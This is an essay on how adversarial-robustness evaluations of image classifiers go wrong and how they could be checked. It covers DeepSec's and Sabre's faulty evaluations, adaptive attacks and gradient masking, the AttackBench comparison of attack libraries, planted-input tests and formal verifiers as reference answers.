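In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini describes what was in effect a proficiency round with two participants. Carlini loaded DeepSec's model into a second framework and checked that the two copies gave the same answer, with the same confidence, for every training and test image. The CleverHans version of FGSM fooled the copy on 61% of images. The altered images also fooled DeepSec's original model 61% of the time, so the difference had to come from the attack code. Carlini could not yet explain what was wrong with it.

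A real round would almost certainly have caught this fault. A one-step attack involves very few implementation choices, so competent groups should get nearly identical results. Even if the provider had used the spread of DeepSec's own code as σ, a result of 30.4% against an assigned value of 66% would have had a z-score of about −5.

Other problems were visible without running any code. In one DeepSec table, an attacker on MNIST did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with a budget of 0.2, although every change allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one. Carlini explains in his draft that the table covered programs for detecting altered images, and that the images were made with FGSM. FGSM changes pixels by the full budget whether or not that helps, so a larger budget makes its changes easier to detect, whereas a better attack could have made a smaller change.

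Some of the budgets were also far too large, going up to 0.6. A budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn any image grey. With 0.6, every pixel can take any value between 0.4 and 0.6, which is enough to draw a faint version of a different image. For CIFAR-10, DeepSec used 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual limit. In a proficiency test the provider sets the budget, so participants could not make this mistake during the round, but the provider would not learn from the round whether they make it elsewhere.

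A test of attack code would also have missed DeepSec's errors in implementing a defence, PGD adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by training it on images altered by the PGD attack. DeepSec's version mixed in unaltered images, used too small a model, and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 83. These differences may explain why DeepSec concluded, contrary to earlier results, that a weaker form of adversarial training worked better.

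### Images made for a different model

DeepSec's most serious problem was its experimental design. It created altered images using an undefended model and then showed the same images to the defended models. Carlini compares this to building a computer that stores the bytes of a number in an unusual order. Existing malware would fail on it, but only until somebody adapted the malware.

This design also distorted the comparison between attacks, because DeepSec tested the defences only on images that had fooled the undefended model. LLC and ILLC both push an image towards the class to which the model gives the lowest probability, LLC in one step and ILLC in many. Against one defended model, ILLC succeeded on 163 images and LLC on about 52, yet LLC looked stronger because its success rate was 39% and ILLC's was 16.3%. LLC's rate was a share of the 134 images on which it had fooled the undefended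 model, while ILLC's was a share of all 1,000.

The owner of DeepSec's code repository defended the design in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (Carlini, 2019), a thread on the project's GitHub page. The owner pointed out that the paper had said early on that its attackers did not know about the defences. The owner argued that attacks tailored to a defence depend heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given attack is the best. Users could also attack most of the defended models directly by loading a different model file.

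Carlini replied that the restriction belonged in the abstract and the conclusion too. A speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work against attackers with full access to the model. The owner's reply did not address the FGSM figure, which Carlini had raised in a separate thread.

The owner was right that nobody can prove a tailored attack to be the best possible. This is a serious difficulty for any scheme that needs an assigned value, but such attacks should still be included, with the result treated as an upper bound. If a provider had circulated one of the defended models and asked for the strongest possible attack, replayed images would probably have given a conspicuously low success rate. The provider would have to specify in the instructions what the attacker knows, or two groups could disagree because they had answered different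 questions.

### Masked gradients and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. Such attacks are necessary largely because of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences and found that seven relied on this effect. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

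Gradients can fail because a defence contains a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or because the defence behaves randomly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard remedies. For a step with no useful slope, the attack can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the image through the real defence but computes the gradient with a similar function that has a useful slope in place of that step. If the step only cleans up the image slightly, the replacement is often a function that returns its input unchanged. For a random defence, the attack computes the gradient several times and averages the results.

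Readers can often spot gradient masking in a paper's results. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the main attack with a gradient-free attack, which uses only the model's outputs. Because it has less information, the gradient-free attack should nearly always do worse. If it does better, the gradients are probably masked. Random noise and adversarial images made for a similar model should also do worse than an attack with full access. Readers can make these comparisons without knowing the model's true robust accuracy.

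Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no evaluations of defences included adaptive attacks in 2017, one third did in 2018 and nearly all did in 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. They contacted every team before publishing. One did not respond, and the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

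Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not mean that every defence published at the time would have been broken. But they did not pick defences for being easy to break, and they reported on every one they selected.

Their attacks were generally simpler than those in the original papers and used only techniques that were already well known. Many of the original teams had reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss that did not reliably indicate whether an attack had succeeded, so even an image that maximised the loss might not fool the model.

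One defence, k-winners-take-all, deliberately masks gradients. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the model's scores change abruptly and the gradient at one point is almost useless for predicting the scores at nearby points. PGD can fail against such a model even if the PGD code is correct.

For this reason, a proficiency test on an ordinary classifier would have missed most of these thirteen failures. It could confirm that a group's PGD code computes the right steps and stays within its budget, but not that the group would recognise when a new defence needs a different loss or kind of search.

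### How Sabre's evaluation failed

Sabre tries to filter adversarial noise out of an image before classifying it. Carlini (2024) explains in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that its published results included figures no sound evaluation could produce. One was an accuracy of more than 60% on MNIST with a budget of 0.5, which is enough for an attacker to hold any model to about 10% by turning every image solid grey.

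The other was an accuracy of 83% without an attack and 94% under attack. Sabre's designers replied that the defence had removed noise from the images and so made them easier to classify. Carlini answered that an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Sabre's accuracy would then have been 83%, so the attack in the paper was weaker than making no change.

Reviewers could have noticed both problems without running any code. They had missed a similar one the year before, when the same conference accepted a paper in which attacks with a budget of 2.5 succeeded only about 30% of the time. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 1 already lets an attacker replace the whole image.

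The cause was a needless use of BPDA. Sabre's noise filter already had a usable gradient, but the code replaced it with an approximation. When Carlini removed the approximation by editing one line, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%, according to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024).

A made-up image with two pixels, *a* and *b*, shows how a replacement gradient can mislead an attack. Suppose that the filter sets both pixels to their average, and that the loss is three times the first filtered value minus twice the second:

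$$L = 3\cdot\frac{a+b}{2} - 2\cdot\frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

The attack should raise both pixels. But if BPDA treats the filter as though it did nothing, the gradient is +3 for *a* and −2 for *b*. The attack then raises *a* and lowers *b* by the same amount, so their average, and therefore the loss, stays the same no matter how many times the step is repeated.

When Carlini reported the fault, Sabre's designers said that the released code had been incomplete, and they published a second version with a rounding step that the paper had not described. The code appears to set the number of decimal places according to Sabre's setting for ε. At 0.3, a common budget for MNIST, it rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, and at 8/255 it rounds to the nearest tenth.

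Rounding undoes some attacks. If an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, rounding to the nearest whole number returns it to 0. But rounding to the nearest tenth can also make a change larger. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can move a pixel from 0.24 to 0.27, and rounding turns this into a change from 0.2 to 0.3. This may be related to the designers' later statement that the fix needed further adjustment for CIFAR-10.

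The rounding step also hid the gradient again. The graph of a rounding function is a staircase with zero slope on each stair, so the attack has no direction to follow. The function's name, diff_round, suggests a smoothed staircase, but that is also nearly flat over much of each stair. This time the attack did need BPDA, which the evaluation had left out. Carlini broke the second version by applying BPDA to the rounding step, again with a one-line change.

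Carlini wrote to the designers six times in six weeks to ask for details of the next fix, and asked the conference's programme chairs for help. The third version arrived in late May 2024, three weeks after Carlini had published the first two attacks. It changed about 300 lines, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line. By then Carlini was tired of the affair and wrote that there was nothing new to learn from the third break.

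According to Carlini, Sabre's designers said they had left the extra components out of the paper for lack of space, and that these were not fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that if the defence fails without a component, the paper should have described it. The designers also claimed that the first release was incomplete, which is plausible, since people do introduce bugs when they tidy up code for publication, as Carlini grants, but cannot explain the impossible figures already in the paper.

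Sabre's team might well have passed a proficiency test on an ordinary classifier, because such a model has no noise filter that they could have applied BPDA to by mistake.

Circulating Sabre itself might not have exposed the fault either. The faulty line was in the file that defines the model, not in the attack, so a provider that sent out the whole package would have given every participant the same misleading gradient. Groups that used the package as supplied would have agreed on a robust accuracy that was far too high. If the provider had scored participants against their consensus, any group that removed the needless BPDA and got 0% would have received the worst score.

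A provider could guard against this by requiring at least one gradient-free attack, which a false gradient cannot affect. But Carlini and colleagues warn that such attacks do poorly against randomised defences, and Sabre's code had a setting for randomness.

### Evaluations since 2024

Some newer defences have looked convincing on better evidence than Sabre's. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the defence whose first attackers exceeded their perturbation budget, had withstood several of the best standard attacks. Its gradients also seemed trustworthy, because following them produced changes that looked to people like the target class. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that ordinary adaptive techniques removed most of its claimed robustness. The corrected paper combines the work of two teams that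 had attacked the defence separately, so a second measurement was already available when the first proved faulty.

Attacks that ignore the defence still make it look too strong in newer applications. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple ways to clean up altered images of web-shop pages before an AI agent reads them, including JPEG compression and adding random noise. Against an attack that ignored the defence, accuracy on 60 pages was 40.0% with compression and 39.6% with noise. An adaptive attack, which used BPDA for the compression and averaged over the noise, cut these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%. The estimates are rough with only 60 pages, but the 95% intervals for compression, 28.3% to 51.7% and 1.7% to 16.7%, do not overlap.

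Privacy research has had the same problem. In a model inversion attack, an attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct images from its training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that researchers had tested defences that change the gradients with fixed attacks at fixed settings. Some of the apparent privacy came from the failure of those attacks.

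Another case involves diffusion purification, a defence that uses an image generator to remove an attacker's changes. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites work showing that software for these defences computed incorrect gradients through the generator's many steps. The review concludes that no single procedure yet handles gradient masking in deterministic, random, multimodal and agent-based settings alike.

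This fits the view of Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but that may not hold for AI agents that can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures how well language models do this with published image defences, and described the task as hard but not intractable for the models of the time. A provider could use an agent that did this reliably to attack each new defence before choosing it as a test item.

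A provider could also test people's skill at adaptive attacks by sending out an unfamiliar defence in every round, as clinical providers send new samples. Supplying a working copy would save participants a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues note that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times longer rebuilding the defences they studied in 2018 than attacking them. Several groups would then attack the same defence, whereas often only the original team does. But a good score on one defence would be weak evidence that a participant would do well on the next, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

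## AttackBench: the same attack run from several code libraries

Carlini found the fault in DeepSec's one-step attack by running another implementation of the attack on the same model. *AttackBench*, whose peer-reviewed version came out in April 2025, extends this kind of comparison to 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. Some came from the attacks' inventors and the rest from six public libraries: AdvLib, ART, CleverHans, DeepRobust, Foolbox and Torchattacks. The team ran them on nine image classifiers, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Because ImageNet needs far more computing, the team left some implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10 out of the ImageNet tests.

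### Counting queries from outside

The team put each model inside a wrapper that passes images and gradients through as usual but keeps count of them. A forward pass runs the model on an image and a backward pass computes a gradient, so an ordinary PGD step costs two passes. The harness (the program that runs the attacks) treats each image as follows:

1. Compute a fingerprint of the image, called a hash. Two teams with matching fingerprints know that they attacked identical images, without having to exchange them.
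2. Set the counters to zero and start the attack on the wrapped model.
3. Keep the smallest change so far that has fooled the model.
4. Once the attack has used 2,000 passes, answer every further forward pass with the correct label and every backward pass with a gradient of zero. The attack can then finish without crashing, but it makes no more progress.
5. Subtract the original image from the best altered image and measure the difference.

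Because of the last step, the harness records the real size of the change to the image, regardless of what the attack's own code calculated. An attack that centres its projection on the wrong image therefore gains no advantage from the error.

Some attacks search directly for the smallest change that succeeds, but PGD and its relatives need a perturbation budget in advance. The harness therefore runs them ten times per image with different budgets and divides the 2,000 passes among the runs. When the budget limits the change to each pixel value, the first run uses 1/255. The harness doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has found one budget that fails and one that works, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between the two. For example, an attack that failed at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeded at 8/255 would next try 6/255.

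### The best-known curve and the optimality score

Nobody knows the smallest change that would fool a model on a given image, so the team used the smallest that any of the implementations had found. From these values they drew a best-known curve, which shows the share of images that the model still classifies correctly as the budget grows. Each attack has a curve of its own, which can never lie below the best-known one. The optimality score ξ measures how close the two are:

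$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{best}}}$$

Here ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack, ε₀ is the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero, and each A is the area under a curve between 0 and ε₀. The score is 100% for an attack that matches the best-known change on every image and 0% for one that finds nothing, because its curve stays flat at ρ.

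Suppose three attacks find the following smallest changes on four images, in units of 1/255, and the model classified all four correctly beforehand.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Image 2 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Image 3 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Image 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Optimality score | 92% | 75% | 0% | 100% |

The best-known curve reaches zero at 8, so ε₀ is 8. Because the model classifies every image correctly before the attack, the area under a curve is the average size of the changes, counting anything above 8 as 8. The area is 5 for the best-known curve and 5.25 for attack A, so A's score is (8 − 5.25)/(8 − 5), or 92%.

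Because this score covers the whole range of budgets, an attack with a low score may still give the right robustness figure at the one budget that a paper reports. Attack C scores 0%, but at a budget of 8/255 it fools the model on all four images, whereas A and B each fool it on three. C is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants the robust accuracy at 8/255.

AttackBench averaged each attack's scores over the models for each dataset. No attack averaged 100%, so even the best one missed something that another had found. On CIFAR-10, the highest average was 97.6% for budgets that cap the change to each pixel value and 92.9% for budgets that cap the Euclidean length of the whole change.

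### Large gaps between copies

The most striking differences involve APGD, AutoAttack's improved form of PGD, which adjusts its own step size. One test used a third kind of budget, which limits the sum of the changes to all pixel values. The scores below come from *AttackBench*.

| Dataset and budget | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sum of changes | 90.9% (original code) | 25.6% (ART) |
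| CIFAR-10, each pixel value | 97.5% (original code) | 77.5% (ART) |
| ImageNet, Euclidean length | 95.9% (AdvLib) | 36.2% (original code) |
| ImageNet, each pixel value | 97.0% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (original code) |

The team traced the first gap to the number of starting points. ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) starts APGD from five random points by default, while the original code starts from one. The query budget allows ten runs of 200 passes with one start, but five full-length starts could bring a single run to 1,000 passes, and the attack would then use up its queries after trying two perturbation budgets.

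This is probably only part of the explanation. The extended version of *AttackBench* reports that ART's APGD used an average of 1,176 passes per image in this test, well below the limit and fewer than the original code's 1,530. The restarts also did little harm under the Euclidean budget. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, ART's APGD scored 95.8% under that budget, close to the original's 97.9%, but only 12% under the sum budget, where the original scored 96%. The default number of restarts was presumably the same under both budgets.

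The two programs may differ in their algorithms as well as in their settings. The tables label the original code APGD-ℓ1, a version that Croce and Hein designed in 2021 for the sum budget, but they label ART's code APGD. If the labels are accurate, some of the gap comes from the difference in algorithms.

On ImageNet, the original code did badly and AdvLib's version did well. The team noticed that the original uses cross-entropy by default, the loss whose gradient vanishes when a model is very confident. AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which compares gaps between the model's raw scores and so does not change when all the scores are multiplied by the same factor. The choice of loss may explain the gap in results, but the team did not report a run with the losses swapped, and on CIFAR-10 the same two versions were nearly level, at 97.5% and about 96% for the per-pixel budget.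 The Euclidean figure is also in some doubt, because the paper's ranking lists the original code alongside AdvLib's as giving similar results.

### Errors or settings?

Both losses are reasonable choices, since each works better against some defences. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran APGD with both losses on several defences, using 100 images for each. Defensive distillation, which trains a model to give extremely confident answers, had a robust accuracy of 99% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR. A defence that tries to detect altered images had a robust accuracy of 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. A careful evaluation would run both and count an image as robust only if both fail on it.

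ART's five restarts are not a mistake either. With unlimited passes, restarts can only help an attack, but they hurt ART's score because AttackBench stops the attack at 2,000 passes. A researcher who runs ART without that limit would lose only time. Similarly, several copies of two other attacks, FAB and CW, differentiate two raw scores separately instead of running one backward pass on their difference. The results are mathematically the same but take nearly twice as many gradient computations.

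A low score in AttackBench may reflect the rules of the comparison as much as the quality of the code. The distinction matters less to someone reading a published robustness figure, since a poorly chosen default and a bug can both make a defence look stronger than it is. It matters more when correcting the problem, because a researcher can change a default in one line, while a bug in a library remains for every user until a maintainer fixes it.

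*AttackBench* also turned up plain errors. It announces five but describes three, all of which stop the program:

- The original code for BB, an attack that begins from an image the model already gets wrong, crashes unless it finds such a starting image for every input.
- DeepFool in Torchattacks fails on a batch of images if a label equals the number of classes, because it then looks for a class beyond the end of the list.
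- FMN in Foolbox crashes in its projection step when the budget limits how many pixel values may change.

FAB in Torchattacks seems to have an error that is harder to notice than a crash. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model with the sum budget, it succeeded on 5% of all images, which is about the share the model gets wrong without any attack. The original code succeeded on 94%, although both made the same average numbers of forward and backward passes. Ecosyste.ms' *Issues*, an index of bug reports, lists an open report that this attack's code is missing its result for this budget. The program probably ran the whole search but didn't return what it found.

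On the undefended model, APGD in Torchattacks made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it never started searching. When the team processed images one at a time instead of in batches of 128, the same code scored 98.5% under the per-pixel budget, matching the original. It is unclear whether the batch problem lies in the library or in the way the harness calls it. An attack that doesn't search should score 0% by the formula above, but the tables give the batched runs about 66%, so at least one of the benchmark's numbers must be wrong.

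### Returning the last attempt

PGD may find an image that fools the model at step 6, then move to one that the model classifies correctly by step 10. The attack has succeeded, but code that returns only the image from step 10 will report a failure.

Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of four popular libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. They repeated the original evaluations of k-winners-take-all, the defence that scrambles its gradients, and of a defence that randomly shifts and rotates its inputs. The attack had found and discarded an adversarial image for 23% of the test images with the first defence and 33% with the second. Correcting this and other faults lowered robust accuracy from 67% to 9% for k-winners-take-all and from 32% to 0% for the other defence. The corrections included averaging over random noise, so the discarded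 images account for only part of the drop.

The fault never appeared on two ordinary models, one undefended and one adversarially trained. Once PGD has moved an input into the wrong class on a smooth model, further steps usually move it deeper into that class. A proficiency test with an ordinary classifier would therefore pass all four libraries. To detect the fault, the provider would need a model on which an attack can succeed at one step and fail at a later one.

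A simple wrapper that saves the best image from the attack would fix the fault, but there is little sign that the libraries have adopted one. None of the four appears to have announced a fix, and in 2025 Cinà and colleagues still described keeping the best image as an improvement over many existing libraries. Foolbox may even have dropped an option that would prevent the fault by stopping the attack as soon as it succeeds. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, the documentation for an earlier version, lists this option, but the Foolbox manual for a later version does not list it for PGD under a Euclidean budget. It is safer for users of these libraries to assume that the fault remains and save the best image themselves.

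AttackBench's own wrapper keeps the best image, so its optimality scores do not penalise this fault. That is reasonable for comparing search methods, but a research group that calls the library directly gets whatever image the library returns, which may be considerably worse than the one AttackBench scored.

### Why the best valid result counts, and not the average

Laboratories that measure glucose can report values that are too high or too low, but an attack on a given image can err only by missing an adversarial input that exists, as long as every counted success is valid. If one group alters the image within the budget and the model gets it wrong, an adversarial input exists, even if every other group failed to find one.

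Suppose five groups attack the same 100 images, all of which the model initially classifies correctly. Four groups succeed on 30 images each, and the fifth succeeds on 70. The average robust accuracy is 62% and the median is 70%, but the fifth group's result shows that the true robust accuracy is at most 30%. If the other four groups between them also succeeded on ten images that the fifth missed, it is at most 20%, which is lower than any single group's result. RobustBench follows the same principle and asks for the best known robust accuracy of each model.

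Agreement between copies of an attack can be badly misleading. Against k-winners-take-all with the per-pixel budget, three versions of FAB scored 0.6%, 0.8% and 4.3%, whereas AdvLib's APGD scored 95.8%. Two of the three FAB versions still had success rates above 97%, because *AttackBench* counts success over all images with no limit on the size of the change, and the changes they found were far larger than necessary. FAB scored between 95% and 99% on the other four CIFAR-10 models, so nothing was obviously wrong with the code. The attack itself did not suit this defence, so faithful copies of it all scored poorly.

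A single invalid success can spoil a comparison based on the best result. In the example with four images, suppose a scaling error makes attack C report a change of 1 on image 4, where the smallest real change is 8. The best-known values become 2, 4, 6 and 1, and ε₀ falls to 6. Attack A's score drops from 92% to 45% and B's from 75% to 45%, while C's rises from 0% to 45%, so the worst attack now ties with the best. Using a robust average instead of the minimum would have limited the damage.

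Every success therefore needs checking before it enters the best-known curve, and AttackBench does this for the attacks its team runs. Outside developers, however, submit files of distances, hashes and pass counts without the altered images. The harness is supposed to produce these files, but nobody could tell from the distances alone whether somebody had modified the harness or whether an altered image contained pixel values outside the valid range. A proficiency test provider should therefore ask for the images too.

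Even with perfect checking, an attack can score 100% and still be weak if all the implementations miss the same small change.

### One team ran everything

AttackBench is closer to a trial of instruments than to a proficiency test, because one team ran all 102 attack implementations. The team mostly kept each library's default settings, though it had to cut CW's usual 10,000 steps to fit the query budget. In practice, each research group chooses its own loss, number of steps and batch size, and it may load the model incorrectly or pass images to the attack on the wrong scale. The case of Torchattacks' APGD suggests that two groups with the same code and model could get completely different results if one processed images singly and the other in batches.

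The AttackBench website suggests that the project's findings could lead to a complete re-evaluation of the state of the art, since faulty attacks may have inflated published results. That may be true, but the team did not rerun any published evaluation with its original settings, so the number of affected papers is unknown.

Other groups can now repeat the comparison with *AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, which offers the framework as an installable package. Two combinations of attack and library are still marked as not working. *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for the newer library SecML-Torch, shows how to run PGD with the same parameters through three code bases, which helps to separate errors from the effects of different settings. If several groups ran the same attacks on the same model and submitted their altered images, the results would test the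 operators as well as the code. They would also test the benchmark, since a second team would have had a good chance of noticing that an attack with no backward passes had scored 66%.

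## Models with known answers: testing the attack instead of the defence

AttackBench's only reference answer is the best result of the attacks it compares. A provider can get an independent answer from a known-answer model, which is a model and a set of inputs for which the provider has established in advance whether adversarial versions exist within the budget. The studies of drug-testing laboratories used spiked and blank urine samples in the same way. Inputs known to have an adversarial version are positive controls, which expose weak attacks. Inputs known to have none are negative controls, and any success that a participant claims on them must be false.

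### Planting an adversarial input

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, made positive controls out of defended models. An attack may work well on one defence and badly on another, so they wanted a test item as close as possible to the defence under evaluation. They kept every layer of the network except the last, which turns the features computed by the earlier layers into class scores. For each image, the test works as follows:

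1. Draw 999 random points from inside the permitted region around the image, and one point from a corner of the region, where every pixel value has changed by the full ε. Leave a small gap between the inner points and the edge.
2. Run these points and the original image through the retained layers to get their features.
3. Train a new last layer with only two classes, so that the original image and the inner points fall in one class and the corner point in the other. If the layer cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
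4. Move the boundary between the classes very close to the corner point, so that an attack cannot cross it too easily. Scale the outputs to the range of the original model's scores, because some attacks fail when scores are very large or very small.
5. Run the original attack on the new model and record whether it finds any permitted point in the second class.

The corner point is an adversarial input within the budget, so a good attack should succeed on every image. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also ran a random search on each model, because passing means little if random guesses do almost as well. In the published version, they report that they had to skip only a few images, all for one defence that behaves randomly.

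### What the planted inputs revealed

The team applied the test to thirteen published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. This set overlaps with the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, but is not the same. Eleven of the original evaluations failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and the failures led the team to find serious faults in the evaluations of the other two.

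In one of these tests, the attack found the planted input for only about 20 of the 512 images (4%). The evaluation code kept updating some of the model's internal statistics, so the model changed during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found every planted input, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

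The other defence adds a detector that rejects suspicious images, so a successful attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. The team ran the test twice, first planting inputs that the detector accepts, then planting inputs that it rejects and reversing its decisions. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but should not pass both. The original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 99% and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

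The stronger attacks passed the test for only nine of the thirteen defences, although the paper's abstract says that stronger attacks pass it. On the other four, they scored below 95% even though they had greatly reduced the measured robustness. An attack can therefore discredit a defence without being close to the best possible.

Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. If the model had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not detect this flaw because its two-class models always classify the original image correctly. In the other, random search found a planted input for more than 75% of the images, and the team could not make the test harder.

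The test must be hard enough to fail weak attacks but not so hard that it fails good ones. For one defence, the team compared three attacks that had measured its robust accuracy as 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As they moved the boundary closer to the planted point, the scores of the two weaker attacks fell, while the strongest attack still found every planted input. This is good evidence that the test can rank attacks on the same defence.

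Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that random search does much worse. This suits a team checking its own work, but a proficiency test provider would have to fix the difficulty before the round, preferably by trying out attacks of known strength.

The test would probably have caught the fault in Sabre's evaluation, because it does not change the noise filter, which caused the misleading gradient. Groups that used the package as supplied would have missed the planted input, even if their results all agreed.

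However, a positive control does not catch an attack that exceeds its budget. The planted point lies at the edge of the permitted region, so code that searches outside the region may cross the decision boundary more easily. The provider therefore also needs inputs on which no attack within the budget can succeed.

### Inputs with a proof of safety

A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove that no permitted change to an input alters the model's answer. Most verifiers calculate how much each number inside the network can change when the input changes within the permitted limits.

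Suppose a model looks at two pixels, *a* and *b*, and its answer is correct as long as the following margin is positive:

$$m = 0.3-\max(0,\,a-b)-\max(0,\,b-a)$$

Both pixels start at 0.5 and the budget is 0.1, so each can range from 0.4 to 0.6. They differ by at most 0.2, so each of the two maximum terms lies between 0 and 0.2. Subtracting both at their largest gives a margin of −0.1, which does not prove that the model is safe. But the two terms can't both be positive. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the second term is zero and the margin is at least 0.1. The same bound holds when *b* is larger, so the model is safe.

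This way of splitting a problem into cases is called branch and bound. A verifier that stops at the first calculation is incomplete, because it may fail to prove something true. A complete verifier keeps splitting and, given enough time, finds either a proof or an adversarial input.

In this example, the smallest budget at which the model can fail is 0.15. If a participant claims a success with a budget of 0.1, either the attack changed at least one pixel by more than 0.1 or the participant made some other mistake, such as loading the wrong model or preparing the image incorrectly. The provider can conclude this from a list of successes without seeing the altered images, provided the proof is right.

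Real networks contain thousands of these maximum terms, called ReLUs, and each one left undecided, because either value could be the larger, may double the number of cases. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared two networks that had 4,804 ReLUs each but were trained differently. The verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on the network with an average of 121 undecided ReLUs per image, and 136 seconds on the one with 546.

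### Exact robust accuracy

If a verifier either proves the model robust or finds an adversarial example for every test image, the provider knows the model's true robust accuracy. The 2017 paper did this for several small MNIST classifiers and compared the results with those from PGD. The classifiers below share an architecture, but each was trained for a different perturbation budget.

| Budget per pixel value | Robust accuracy according to PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Gap in points |
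|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

PGD was nearly perfect at the smallest budget but missed adversarial inputs for 976 of the 10,000 test images at the largest. Establishing this did not require comparing PGD with other attacks.

A reported robust accuracy above the exact value shows that the attack is weak, and one below it shows that some of the counted successes are false. In the last row, 5,102 images are proved safe and the model can be made to fail on the other 4,898. Suppose a group's code finds 4,200 of those failures but also counts 900 false successes on the safe images. The group would report a robust accuracy of 49.00%, which is 2.02 points below the exact value, so at least 202 of the successes must be false. Comparing the results image by image would show all 900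 false successes and the 698 failures that the code missed.

Exact results also reveal the mistake that the planted inputs did not detect. The model in the last row misclassifies 26.13% of the images without any attack. If attack code altered some of these images so that the model classified them correctly, its list of failures would omit images that the model misclassifies unaltered.

For larger models, the verifier usually runs out of time on some images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for a CIFAR-10 classifier with the usual budget of 8/255. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, a leading verifier proved 35.49% of the 10,000 test images safe and left 1.34% unsettled, so the true robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. A group that reported 40% would have missed successful attacks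 on at least 317 images, and one that reported 34% would have counted at least 149 false successes.

For another CIFAR-10 model, with a budget of 2/255, the verifier could not settle 14.33% of the images, which makes the range too wide to be very useful. The provider chooses the input set, so it can leave those images out of the round. Preparing such a set is already routine in research on verifiable models. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes running AutoAttack first, then running progressively stronger verifiers on the images that AutoAttack fails to break, ending with a complete verifier.

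The choice of images also determines how well the round separates good attacks from mediocre ones. In the 2017 paper, PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial input when the smallest successful change was close to the budget. A provider could therefore favour images for which that change is just within the budget.

Verifiers can also supply the smallest change that fools a model, in place of the best-known value that AttackBench uses. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that one leading attack came within 12% of the proven minimum on a small MNIST model. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) found that the changes from a pool of strong attacks were on average 4.09% larger than the verifier's on MNIST and 2.21% larger on CIFAR-10. The 2023 paper also collected the adversarial inputs in a public dataset, UG100, for testing new attacks,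 much as NIST publishes reference data for statistics software.

### How the verifiers' competition checks answers

A negative control is only as reliable as the verifier behind it, and verifiers have bugs too. VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers, has to score tools on problems whose answers nobody knows in advance. For each problem, a tool may report a proof, submit a counterexample (an input that breaks the required property) or give no answer. Under the 2026 rules, a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no answer scores zero.

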